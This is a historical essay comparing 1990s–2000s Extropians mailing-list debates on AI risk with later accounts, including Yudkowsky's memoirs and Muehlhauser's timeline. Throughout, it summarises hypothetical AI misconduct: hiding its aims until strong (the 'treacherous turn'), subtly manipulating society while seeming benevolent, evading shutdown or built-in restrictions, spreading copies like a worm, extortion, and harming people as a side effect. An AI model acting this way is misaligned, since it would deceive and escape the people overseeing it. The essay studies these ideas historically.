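One reader in the discussion of Dickens's argument objected that the two maximizers are different ideas with different lessons, and that the history of one is no reason to stop using the other. The reader also wrote that by renaming the entry, which served as a label for existing posts, the editors had removed from the record the version of the paperclip maximizer that actually became known. The objection seems right. If someone finds Yudkowsky's missing message, it will show what he had in mind when he wrote it, but it won't change the fact that people spent years discussing badly specified paperclip factories.

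Yudkowsky has himself helped keep the literal version in use. A separate wiki page he wrote with others, *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent in terms of real paperclips. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so it values a hundred paperclips that last ten seconds the same as one that lasts a thousand. The definition includes nothing about squiggles or how the agent came to want paperclips.

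## Histories and timelines built on the archives

Several writers have used the Extropians list to trace where the debate about AI risk began, and they make two different claims. One is that the ideas in today's debate were already on the list in the 1990s, which anybody can check against the stored messages and older books. The other is that the people and organisations in the debate came out of the list. This is a claim about influence, and the messages are only part of the evidence for it.

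### What the writers used and what they claimed

Luke Muehlhauser's timeline is the most careful of these works on the history of ideas, though it hardly covers the list. Muehlhauser (2012) gave a year and a source for each new idea about AI as a catastrophic risk, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993, leaving out works that only discussed whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. He covered the years after 1993 in one paragraph. He said there that hundreds of discussions on the list had contained important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public, but he named none of these ideas. The timeline is therefore good evidence of what members could have inherited, but it doesn't show which ideas they added.

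The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok read the list and, in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023), announced two essays, one about the archived messages and one about forecasts from 1995. He was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) members had already covered in 1996. For 1996, the public archive holds only the last five months of messages. In the forecasts, Drexler, Nick Szabo (a pioneer of digital money) and five others estimated when people would live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. The forecasts are older than the public archive, so they must have another source.

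Jon Evans's 2022 series "Extropia's Children" is about the list's influence. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* begins with Yudkowsky joining the list as a teenager in the nineties. Evans calls this the seed of the AI risk movement, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), some bizarre cults and Bitcoin. The series also covers Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which brought many readers to his ideas. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) collects the seven chapters and adds updates on events such as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had given heavily to effective altruist causes.

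A line of influence from the Extropians through Yudkowsky is plausible for the AI risk movement but, taken literally, fails for Bitcoin. Reboil lists four articles by Szabo and two by Hal Finney in *Extropy*, whose last issue came out in 1996. Both men are often suspected of being Bitcoin's inventor. Yudkowsky seems to have joined the mailing list only around that time, so he probably had very little to do with any influence the Extropians had on Bitcoin.

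The boldest claim about influence comes from *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, in which a speaker traces everything people now discuss about advanced AI and its risks to the Extropians. For its account of the list, the episode relies on interviews with More, Vita-More and the journalist Keach Hagey, and on recordings of Yudkowsky's talks, but quotes no list messages. One of the recordings undercuts the claim, because in it Yudkowsky credits the term "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, who was writing about the idea decades before the list existed.

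*More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science journalist Adam Becker, is hostile to the Extropians, whereas the podcast is fascinated by them. The book is a critique of Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about superintelligence, space settlement and immortality, which come partly from the Extropians. But where a belief came from is poor evidence of whether it is true. A critic of AI risk would get more help from the list's sceptics, who replied to the first surviving public warnings within hours.

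Academics have asked other questions about the same movement. Finn Brunton's *Digital Cash* (2019) treats the Extropians as part of the prehistory of cryptocurrency. Apolline Taillandier, who studies political thought, has written about how transhumanist visions changed from boundless expansion to existential threat. For this kind of work, an ordinary message can be as useful as a pioneering one because it shows what members took for granted, and a dating error of a few months seldom matters. But the lost years can still mislead anyone trying to date a turn from hope to fear, because the anxious messages of 1993 are missing from the public archive.

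### The argument of August and September 1996

Tabarrok's claim is easy to test, because within six weeks of the public archive's start, members were arguing about whether an AI could wipe out humanity. In McFadzean's archive, most messages in that argument have the subject line "Thinking about the future...".

On 25 August Peter Voss, a subscriber, called for major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI completely outsmarted people. He thought that if people could work out what they valued and why, they would have a chance of developing AI that shared their purposes. Sandberg replied, under a subject line beginning "Controlling AI", that it was very hard to give an AI preassigned goals because an AI that was flexible enough, or that evolved, would probably change them.

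More was also worried. He expected superintelligence to arrive before really good robots, so the first superintelligences would run on the computer networks that people relied on for crucial functions. They might need people for physical work, which would leave humans in a strong position, but they could still use the networks for extortion on a massive scale. He concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values and motivations they built into these systems.

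Hanson answered less than two hours later that More attributed too much to values and too little to social institutions. He wrote that the United States was not usually at war with Mexico, and that this had little to do with how much Americans valued Mexican lives. Nations deter each other with armies, laws deter crime, and people need one another. He saw little to fear from AIs that were not enslaved, owned property, and had allies among nations and companies, except that an AI might be willing to do your job for less money. Pressed four days later, Hanson said that in the worst case people would hunt down and kill a violent AI, and might kill its kin as well if that was not enough of a deterrent.

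On 3 September Bostrom, who then signed himself "Nicholas", explained why this might not work. He wrote ">AI" for an AI greater than human. If a moderately clever one misbehaved in a laboratory, somebody would switch it off, and if it ran a banking system, the losses might be large but survivable. But he had in mind a machine a million times faster than a human brain. It might steer a whole society through subtle suggestions, each reasonable in itself, while appearing to be decent and to care about people's welfare. How far it could go would depend on how many overlooked regularities in human behaviour it could discover in a few years, and on how close society already was to disaster, for instance through a laboratory virus or a quarrel between China and the United States. He thought that a single malicious AI of this kind would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades.

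Three members replied the same day. Hanson agreed that people would be at the mercy of one mean super-AI if the rest of the world was far behind. He compared this to one person controlling any vastly superior technology. But he thought no AI would realistically be far ahead of the others, so the AIs could police each other.

Dan Clemmensen thought Bostrom had been too mild. He argued that an AI could add computing capacity, use its greater intelligence to find further improvements, and rapidly repeat the process. He expected a malicious AI to need weeks, not the decades Bostrom had allowed. He added that an AI was likely to destroy humanity "as a side effect" unless it actively aimed to preserve it. This remark is almost six years older than Leitl's message of June 2002, so it has a better claim to be the first surviving mention of unintended extermination in the public archive. Clemmensen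 did not explain why this outcome was likely, what the AI would be doing, or why that would kill people.

The third reply came from Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*. He accepted that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation if that was its main project, but doubted that it would keep such a project. He argued that a mind with many aims would find cooperation with humans useful for most of them, so those aims would outweigh a taste for destruction, much as people's interest in money, sex and consensual power usually outweighs their bloodlust. He wondered whether he was refusing to see the danger and asked for solid counterarguments.

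A good reply is that cooperation restrains a person because other people are roughly as strong and have things to offer. An AI that could do everything people do, more cheaply, would lose that reason to cooperate, and it could want the land and materials they were using without any desire for destruction. Clemmensen's side effect points towards this reply, but neither man developed it in these messages.

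The next day Bostrom took up Hanson's point instead. He attributed to Clemmensen the view that an AI might think of a radical improvement to its own design, become more intelligent and speed up further. If it had access to a nanotechnology laboratory, it could win before anyone else knew there was a contest. Even if progress was slow and there were many AIs, they would in effect be the first one's offspring, and might inherit its values and tacitly agree to get rid of people.

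He then asked why the first AI would be bad at all and suggested three possible causes: an accident in its programming, a bad group of builders, or moral convergence, meaning that any sufficiently intelligent being might come to see that annihilating humans was for the best. He added in brackets that perhaps people should let it happen in that last case. Policing would fail in the second and third cases even if progress was slow, because all the AIs would share the same values.

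Hanson and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how far ahead of its rivals the first superintelligence would be. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this in a long public debate in 2008. Tabarrok is right in this respect, and a reader who knows only the later debate will recognize the main positions of 1996.

### Whether to build in human values

In December 1996 a subscriber suggested leaving certain values "inerasably etched" on a new superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this line of thought "the greatest known danger to humanity", in capitals, and ranked it above nuclear war and runaway nanomachines, which might leave some survivors.

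He was warning against an attempt to make AI safe. He believed that a superintelligence would be ethical because it could override its emotions, and that forcing it to protect humans would interfere with the ethics it would otherwise work out. He expected it to look for ways around the restriction and eventually get past it. It might then turn on people, with its emotional maturity no greater than a flatworm's. Even if the restriction held, he feared a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge, as in *With Folded Hands*, the 1947 story about overprotective robots.

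Two years later Yudkowsky had the same argument with Bostrom. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence would not necessarily be moral, because it should be able to recognise good and bad but might not be motivated to act on them. He therefore wanted to build in strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that placed great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was exactly the wrong answer. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition, which kept people alive for billions of years and forbade them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers should tell the AI to seek correct answers and leave morality to it.

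He put the chance that imposed values would lead to "paradise" rather than extermination at 1 per cent. People would also have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same constraints. He estimated that imposing lasting constraints on human goals would reduce the chance by another factor of 100, which makes it one in ten thousand. He gave no basis for either estimate.

Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that smart safeguards could reduce the risk from a bad definition, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the coming of superintelligence to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat, the earlier the better. He would favour human survival even if that was slightly immoral, because people want to survive and the universe had enough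 resources to be generous. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence.

The usual case for AI risk today combines a worry about wording with a worry about motivation, which neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had put together in these messages. Yudkowsky saw how badly a simple rule about human survival could turn out, but he thought a free superintelligence would find the right answer by itself. Bostrom recognized that it might know the right answer and not care, though he expected a few good clauses to solve the wording problem.

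Another subscriber, Billy Brown, raised a third objection to Bostrom's plan in February 1999. He imagined an AI given the directive that harming humans is wrong. The AI might extend this to sentient life, then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow was as bad as killing a person. If its programming also permitted force to prevent murder, it might blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom replied that this could easily be avoided by giving the AI a desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. He made a similar suggestion in his 2003 paper.

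Brown thought an AI that redesigned its own goal system would be a worse case. He argued that the mechanism it used to interpret its values might change completely, so no special coding could guarantee the interpretation people wanted. People would be left with the equivalent of a written list of principles, which not even two humans could agree on. He preferred to explain human ideas about morality to such AIs and let them decide.

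Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?" The only standard available to the AI would be its existing goals. This argument covers an AI that deliberately chooses different values, but not one that damages its values by mistake while rewriting itself, which was closer to what Brown feared.

### Indifference in the threads of 1999 and 2000

By March 1999 a subscriber called den Otter was planning to escape danger in a space vehicle that could keep people alive for at least ten years, perhaps by settling Mars. Yudkowsky thought there was effectively no chance that some people would become superhuman and keep their own selves while others died. In his view, anyone whose self survived would not kill the rest, so everybody would share the same fate.

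In September 2000 another subscriber, Zero Powers, asked why an AI would want to be friendly. He imagined that in its place he would resent spending time on humanity's puny problems. Yudkowsky answered that Powers would feel that way because he was an evolved human, with a self-centred point of view that an AI need not have. Two days later Jon Reeves, who usually only read the list, asked what motive a superintelligence could have for exterminating billions of people, since he thought this would take a lot of time and energy even for a superintelligence.

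Yudkowsky replied "None" to the objection that extermination would be pointless. The possibility under discussion was that the AI would see no particular difference between people and other matter and would use them "for spare parts". His answer is much clearer than Clemmensen's sentence of 1996 because he was responding to that objection. On this view, the AI kills people to get material, not for the sake of killing them.

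In the same thread, Leitl described a different danger. He predicted that the first AI on the network would spread altered copies of itself like a worm. Copying a program is much faster than adding computers to run it, so the copies would immediately run short of resources and have to compete for them. Competition would favour the copies that were best at taking resources, so his scenario doesn't require a malicious AI or a badly chosen goal.

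Yudkowsky's solution by then was to make the AI want the right things. He advised programmers not to worry about loopholes in their instructions, since a properly friendly AI would have no wish to exploit them. If the friendly action were a loophole, closing it would amount to ordering the AI to be unfriendly. The advice helps only programmers who have already made their AI friendly, and he did not explain in that passage how they would know they had.

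### How much of the later argument was there in 1996

A later list by Yudkowsky is convenient for comparison. In 2016 he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of several statements about AI risk Caplan denied, and Caplan (2016) reprinted them with his replies. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an AI will not automatically be nice. Caplan accepted that part but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge. The second is instrumental convergence, that very different goals lead to some of the same harmful steps. Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximizer.

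The thread of August and September 1996 has neither thesis in full. Bostrom assumed a malicious AI for most of his argument and gave only two words to programming accidents as a possible cause. He also allowed that intelligent beings might converge on the same values, which the orthogonality thesis denies. He did not clearly separate knowing what is good from wanting to do it until December 1998. The idea that an indifferent AI could use people as material appears in his reply to Brown in March 1999 and in Yudkowsky's reply of September 2000. Yudkowsky had mentioned "spare atoms" in November 1996, but only to dismiss the idea.

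The conclusions and the quarrel over speed were already there in 1996, but two of the main reasons people now give for those conclusions came later. Tabarrok's surprise is justified if he meant the range of topics, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the debate has only repeated itself since.

In 1993, subscribers to the private list asked how anyone could verify that a neural network had really learned to obey, a question close to the central concerns of current research. None of the 1996 messages described here repeats it, so good arguments could drop out of the discussion over time.

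Later writers also had examples to test their ideas against. A long-time member, commenting on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, remarked that discussing self-improving AI as a hypothetical was different from discussing it with examples in public view that at least technically qualified. Members in 1996 had no such system to examine, so their estimates of weeks and decades rested on reasoning alone. Bostrom's view of the speed changed, and in the 2003 paper he thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

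### Ideas older than the list

Muehlhauser's timeline shows how much of this was already in print. The table compares some of his entries with threads from the list. The last column gives a clear example of each, though not necessarily the first.

| Idea | In Muehlhauser's timeline | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| A self-improving machine could quickly surpass people, so its goals matter | Good, 1959 | Clemmensen, September 1996 |
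| People may be unable to switch a superintelligence off | Good, 1970 | Bostrom, September 1996 |
| A safe robot would need a nearly complete knowledge of human purposes | Versenyi, 1974 | Brown, February 1999 |
| A machine could hide its aims until it was strong enough | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Bostrom, September 1996 |
| Build the superintelligence first and let it work out ethics | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky, December 1998 |
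| Delay may be more dangerous than haste | Moravec, 1988 | Yudkowsky, December 1998 |
| AIs of similar strength would restrain one another | No entry | Hanson, September 1996 |

By 1959 Good had already made a fairly complete case for caution. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. He had hinted at the mechanism in 1951, when he wrote that a machine would probably overtake its makers once it could program itself. By 1970 he had also proposed an association to study the implications of superintelligent machines.

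A match between two texts does not show that the later author had read the earlier one. For some entries, there is good evidence of how list members could have encountered the earlier work. Yudkowsky named *With Folded Hands*, one of Muehlhauser's entries, in his December 1996 message. *Extropy* published a review of Moravec's *Mind Children* in its second issue, before the list existed. Good's work could have reached members through Vinge, who quoted him in the 1993 essay on the singularity. Members sometimes traced the origins of ideas themselves. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, told the list that many key ideas behind the singularity were in "Science Fiction is Too Conservative", a May 1961 article by G. Harry Stine that is not one of Muehlhauser's entries.

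In 1974 the philosopher Versenyi discussed the "slave paradox" of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that people want machines to be both independent and subservient. He argued that robots could be perfectly safe only if their makers knew all human purposes, needs and desires in every situation that might arise. Asimov's laws would not solve this, because a robot forbidden to harm people must know what harms them. The 1993 subscriber reached much the same paradox in thinking that training a network for independent thought conflicted with training it for servility. Nothing in the surviving messages described here suggests that he or Brown had read Versenyi. They probably thought of it themselves, and Muehlhauser hoped such timelines would help people count independent discoveries.

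The timeline includes nothing like Hanson's argument, partly because Muehlhauser was collecting reasons for concern. The argument was not new to the list. In the chapter that Hanson reviewed in July 1993, Moravec described robot companies acting together against outlaws. In 1996 Hanson added the comparison with existing institutions, which keep the peace among parties who don't much care for one another.

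### Mistakes that recur

Members of the list were arguing about how to control AIs by the summer of 1993, but the public archive begins in 1996, and people keep mistaking its start for the start of the debate. In March 2001 a subscriber, Randy Smith, quoted in a reply by Burch, proposed collecting the list's failed predictions and asked others to confirm that the list had begun in the mid-1990s. Smith had tried to collect them once and given up because the archive's search tool was too slow, so the archive shaped both his idea of the list's age and what he could find in it. Tabarrok did not make this mistake outright, but readers could easily make it from his phrase "already in 1996".

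Reading later terms into old messages is harder to notice. In a December 1996 post, Yudkowsky described a powerful AI that turns on humanity and squashes people like bugs. He was objecting to giving an AI fixed values at all, and he expected an unconstrained superintelligence to be ethical. Somebody who found the post by searching for "danger to humanity" could misread it as an early warning about AI with the wrong values. The post is good evidence for dating a fear of badly made safeguards, but it is also evidence against the view that he already held his later position.

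Muehlhauser ran a milder version of the same risk. He described Ryan's novel with the terms "convergent instrumental goals" and "treacherous turn", which Bostrom introduced decades later. He made clear where the terms came from, and it would be difficult to compare a novel with a philosophy paper without them. But they make the older works look more like each other, and more like Bostrom's, than they are. Ryan told a story about one program that pretended to be dead, while "treacherous turn" refers to Bostrom's general argument that good behaviour in a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

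Historians also focus on the members who became famous. Evans built his opening around Yudkowsky. *The AI Doomers* introduces the list through Julian Assange, Marvin Minsky, Shane Legg and Bostrom before focusing on Yudkowsky, and Mindplex presented it through four well-known people who had met to debate in January 2026. None of these accounts mentions Clemmensen. Yet in his message of 4 September 1996, Bostrom credited Clemmensen with the argument about runaway self-improvement, which Bostrom had left out of his own case the day before. A historian who read only Bostrom's posts and missed the name in brackets would credit the argument to Bostrom. Brown's objections likewise prompted Bostrom to ask what standard an AI would use to improve its goals.

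Dates for the group itself are sometimes wrong too. In the podcast, a speaker calls the Extropians a "1980s group of futurists", and the episode's summary repeats the decade. The magazine dates from 1988, but the online forum that the episode describes began in 1991. Moving the forum back a decade would place it before Moravec's book and Vinge's essay, which its members had read. More's remark in the episode that the list was one of the first internet forums of its kind also needs care, because mailing lists were well established by 1990 and a standard for their digests had already been published.

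### What the histories get right

Most of these mistakes concern who had an idea first, and they weaken the claim about influence less. Good had the central argument in 1959 and in 1970 wanted an association to study it, but no movement formed around him. On the list, people who took the subject seriously met each other, disagreed every day for years and then set up organisations. An accurate account of Butler, Good and Versenyi does not explain why so many people work on AI risk now. Evans and the podcast partly explain it, even if they give one teenager too much of the credit.

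Interviews can also reveal things that the archives don't contain. More recalled in the podcast that Yudkowsky visited him and Vita-More at their home in California when Yudkowsky was about fifteen or sixteen. Such a visit may have mattered as much as a year of messages but would leave little or no trace in message headers. Anyone relying only on the stored messages would underestimate how well these people knew each other.

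Muehlhauser gives no support for his remark that list discussions fed into published work, but he is right in at least one case. In February 1999, Bostrom asked Brown a question that contains, in five words, the argument for stable goals he made in his 2003 paper.

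## Members' memories compared with their posts

Writers often date the start of concern about AI risk to Yudkowsky's change of mind. He once urged people to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and he now warns that it would kill everyone. In September 2008 he described the early part of that change in autobiographical posts. His messages from 1996 to 2003 mostly confirm the order of events he gave. They also show that he thought the risk of extinction was large well before he later remembered seeing any danger.

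### Yudkowsky's account of 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the series quickly, publishing five posts on consecutive days from 15 to 19 September. It first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and is now on LessWrong. He refers to his past selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2000". In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) he traced his early outlook to Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology that he read at nine. The book left him suspicious of anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either easy applause or a ban.

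His argument of 1997 is in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which the website Read the Sequences reprints. He didn't know whether life had a meaning, but he thought he could ignore the possibility that it had none. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and *V*(*a*) the value of an action *a* if it does. If nothing has value in a meaningless world, the expected value of the action is

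*p* × *V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice between them. He argued that people needed a superintelligence to find the meaning of life because they had failed to discover it themselves. In his view, anyone who objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case building one was not wrong either. By 2008 he thought the argument had more flaws than he could count, including his assumption that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it.

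According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky began in 2000 to think about a backup morality that programmers could write into an AI in case life was meaningless. In 2001 this was still only a contingency plan. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he broke fully with his earlier views in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done.

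Yudkowsky warned readers that memory is fallible and said he did not trust his own reconstruction of the old argument. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he admitted that he struggled to remember why he had held one of his opinions in 2000. He also refused to reread his old writings because it was too painful. This made mistakes more likely, but it also made his account independent of the archive, so where the two match, historians have two sources instead of one.

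### 1996 and 1997: an argument slightly older than he remembered

The posts from 1996 fit the account well. On 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* a web page about the singularity that included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In another message that month, he assured a subscriber that the Powers, his name for superhuman minds, would share a single, obvious ethical system and would have nothing to fight about. He also saw no reason for them to keep a drive to survive.

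He gave his reasons on 3 December, in a message that survives in McFadzean's archive. He argued that most goals serve some further goal, as when somebody crosses a room to get a tissue, and that a mind that questioned all its goals would eventually ask whether any goal justified itself. He called such a goal the Meaning of Life. He had not found it, so his interim goal was to reach the singularity and find it that way. He expected a Power to reason similarly and therefore to be ethical, provided it could override whatever goals its makers had built in. The Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether people ended up as spare atoms.

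This message contains both halves of the argument that Yudkowsky assigned to "Eliezer1997" and lacks only the step about expected value. Anyone who took the label as a date would therefore place the core of the argument up to a year too late.

The year 1997 is harder to check because Yudkowsky was away from the list for part of it. In *Ethics and Morality*, posted on 4 October, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled expressing his controversial views "the last time I left" and said he was thinking of leaving again. He had often reviewed those last posts and hoped to explain himself better. He may have worked out the expected value argument while he was away, when the list would have had no record of it.

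### 1998 and 1999: the danger he forgot

Yudkowsky's later account is wrong about whether he thought AI was dangerous when he was young. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he recalled assuming that any movement towards superintelligence was good, "without a hint of danger". He described his change of mind in 2001 as giving up the belief that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

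His posts contain more than a hint. Bostrom had opened their debate on 4 December 1998 by attacking the premise that nobody knows what is objectively moral. Everyone on the list, he argued, knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people already knew some moral truths, one of them might be that those now alive should get the chance to survive the singularity. It would then be right to postpone it for a year if the delay greatly improved everyone's chances. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would follow the same reasoning if it was correct. But if such minds were not bound by morality, he added, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out except to try it.

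Three months later, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of "making it" at no more than 30 per cent, in a passage that den Otter quoted in a reply of 25 March 1999. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. In another message in the same thread, he called the Powers' treatment of humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Billy Brown quoted that sentence on the morning of 26 March. If "making it" meant only reaching the singularity, the coin flip would reduce humanity's chance of survival to at most 15 per cent. If it also meant surviving the singularity, the chance was still at most 30 per cent, so on either reading he thought people would probably die.

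By March 2000 den Otter was caricaturing Yudkowsky as someone who thought extinction was fine as long as the AIs found the meaning of life. Yudkowsky corrected the wording in a passage preserved in den Otter's message of 18 March. He said there was "a significant chance" that AIs would wipe people out, but that nobody could avoid facing that risk for ever, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to wipe people out first.

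His 1997 argument probably explains the lapse. It held that extinction by a superintelligence was no reason not to build one, because either it would be right or nothing would be. He could therefore give extinction a probability of one half, recommend building a superintelligence anyway, and later remember only the recommendation. He also had a motive to simplify, since he was writing lessons in how to reason, and the lesson is clearer if his younger self saw no danger than if he saw it and went ahead.

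Yudkowsky's confession is misleading about dates, although confessions are usually good evidence because people seldom invent their own mistakes. A reader relying on it would conclude that he began to see AI as a threat to human survival in 2000 or 2001, but he had told the whole list in March 1999 that the odds were even.

### 2000: where the doubt came from

In the account, the doubt begins in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. This breaks the argument of 1997, because people's wishes would then give actions different values even in a meaningless world. The zero in the second term becomes a quantity *W*(*a*) that depends on the action, so it no longer drops out. Such people would also have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes.

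The only person Yudkowsky mentioned in this connection was Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Atkins would presumably prefer to stay alive, and Yudkowsky did not want to take money from someone who might regret giving it.

Two subscribers had already put the point to Yudkowsky on the list. In December 1998 Bostrom defended favouring human survival even if it meant some moral loss. In March 1999 den Otter wrote that if objective morality told him to die, he would ignore it. He also thought that a rational person would give up almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become superhuman himself. Den Otter therefore had a motive for opposing the project, the same one that Yudkowsky later remembered working out alone.

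Yudkowsky (2000) also offered den Otter a solution, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* on 12 March. He wrote that if all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same goals, nobody can do anything about it. Otherwise, programmers might give a mind instructions that it would follow "for lack of anything better to do". The instructions would include letting den Otter upload himself and increase his intelligence, but not letting him harm others. Yudkowsky called such a mind the Sysop Mind, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would have to stay more intelligent than den Otter, and would probably give him access to the outside world only through an interface it controlled. Yudkowsky argued that den Otter should support the project whatever his own goals were, because the instructions would let people pursue almost any goal.

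This is recognisably the backup morality of the 2008 account, but it predates the Singularity Institute by four months. According to a note in Yudkowsky (1999), *The Plan to Singularity*, the Institute was created in July 2000. Unless Atkins was already paying for the work in March, his money cannot have prompted the idea, though it may have been a reason to take it more seriously. Yudkowsky might still have had the idea independently of Bostrom and den Otter. It is much harder to believe that he had "just now thought of the whole issue", as he put it in 2008, because he had been arguing with subscribers about built-in values since December 1996.

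The same note suggests a smaller slip. In 2008 he recalled giving up, in 2001, the idea of developing AI as an open-source project. He certainly held the idea on 30 August 1999, when he described a plan in which open-source code, a worldwide network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory would bring about the singularity before anyone had time to panic. But according to the note, the Institute did not plan to use an open-source method, and the document's copyright dates end in 2000, so he had probably dropped the idea some months earlier than he remembered.

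### 2001 to 2003: a break without a dated message

Yudkowsky remembered adjusting his views in small steps in 2001, admitting a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, while still arguing for speed. His posts give the same impression. On 12 June 2001, three days before the date on *Creating Friendly AI*, he discussed whether people should have children before the singularity. He thought a child born in time might play a part in it, especially if raised as an Extropian. Nothing in the message suggests that he had recently discovered that AI could be dangerous.

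By Yudkowsky's account, the break of late 2002 was sudden. He realised that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write an AI's code. He did not announce this in any known message from those months. Under the 2008 post, a commenter quoted something Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002, but could not tell whether it came before or after the break. Yudkowsky wrote there that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence. He would contribute his ideas if somebody provided at least $100 million a year, but he thought humanity was not paying enough attention, and Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, "goes on ticking".

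The ticking suggests a date before the break, since he later said that he had needed to put the clock out of his mind. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice a deadline without basing decisions on it. Two other messages set wider limits. In June 2002 he was still telling Leitl that a self-improving AI would not turn out hostile by default, and in March 2003 he wrote the sentence about paperclips. His date of late 2002 falls between the two messages, so the archive is consistent with it but does not confirm it.

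Even then, Yudkowsky still meant to build a superintelligence once he knew how. When the AI researcher Shane Legg questioned his strategy in 2008, he replied that the problems of Friendly AI were the problems of building general AI, with the unstable solutions crossed out. Mindplex reported that at the January 2026 debate he regarded Friendly AI as a failed project. If a timeline gives a single year for his change of view, that year could mark his estimate of even odds of extinction in 1999, his backup morality in 2000, his decision to stop in 2002, or his later opposition to anyone building superintelligence.

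### McFadzean on the list's descendants

David McFadzean, who took over the list in 1996, made a much broader claim in a 2025 essay. *The Future Is Extropian*, a published set of notes on the essay, calls him Axios. According to the notes, he traced Bitcoin, research on general AI, the rationalist movement around LessWrong, crypto-anarchism and the study of existential risk to the Extropian community. He described the list as a "distributed research environment" in which cryptographers, economists, philosophers and others tested one another's ideas.

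His testimony is strongest on his own career. His messages of July 1996 confirm that he ran the list. He also recalled serving as a director of the Extropy Institute from 2001 to 2004, and working from 2001 to 2003 at a2i2, an AI company, with Peter Voss and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Voss was working with him there five years after calling for progress in ethics. An insider's history is most useful for connections like this, because an archive of messages is a poor record of who worked together.

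Membership of the list does not show that a person got an idea there, so the claim of common descent needs other evidence. Some members also belonged to the Cypherpunks, and their work on digital money could equally be part of that list's history. I. J. Good had made the central argument about AI risk before most subscribers were born. McFadzean also presents his current philosophy as a continuation of the Extropian tradition, which gives him an interest in making the tradition look important. Whoever compiled the notes raised the same doubts, and asked whether similar ideas might have arisen independently from the technology of the time.

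McFadzean attributed the list's success partly to its norms of conduct, especially direct criticism in good faith and a willingness to revise one's views. The debate between Bostrom and Yudkowsky is a fair test of this. They answered each other bluntly and within days, but Bostrom's last reply proposed that they agree to disagree. Fifteen months later, Yudkowsky suggested something close to Bostrom's plan, in a different thread and to a different person. The norms seem to have worked, but too slowly for someone reading a single thread to notice.

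### The conversations of 2026

In the January debate, Yudkowsky argued for a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Max More stressed the opposite risk, saying that everyone is dying of old age and that general AI could help. Their posts from 1996 had different emphases. In August of that year, More warned that the first superintelligences might use computer networks for extortion, and three months later Yudkowsky urged everyone to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

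The Mindplex report, written by a self-described transhumanist, describes the debate as feeling like an Extropian revival, with the same people discussing the same issues. The issues were the same, but the comparison hides how far individuals had moved. So does the report's remark that Yudkowsky changed his mind "very radically", which suggests one change where the posts show several. Natasha Vita-More's comment that the participants had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned" is good evidence of how the group gets on, but their friendship does not make Yudkowsky's and Sandberg's rival claims to the paperclip maximizer any easier to check.

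In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco and More recalled that the movement had foreseen cryptocurrency and smart contracts, and the articles by Szabo and Finney in *Extropy* support this. But people tend to bring up the forecasts that came true, and a fair assessment would also have to count Yudkowsky's estimates of March 1999, which put a nanotechnology war before 2015 and runaway AI in 2020. Prisco did recall that he used to find the projected dates unrealistically optimistic. Recent progress in AI has made him more hopeful, while More has become more cautious about the short term.

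### Using testimony well

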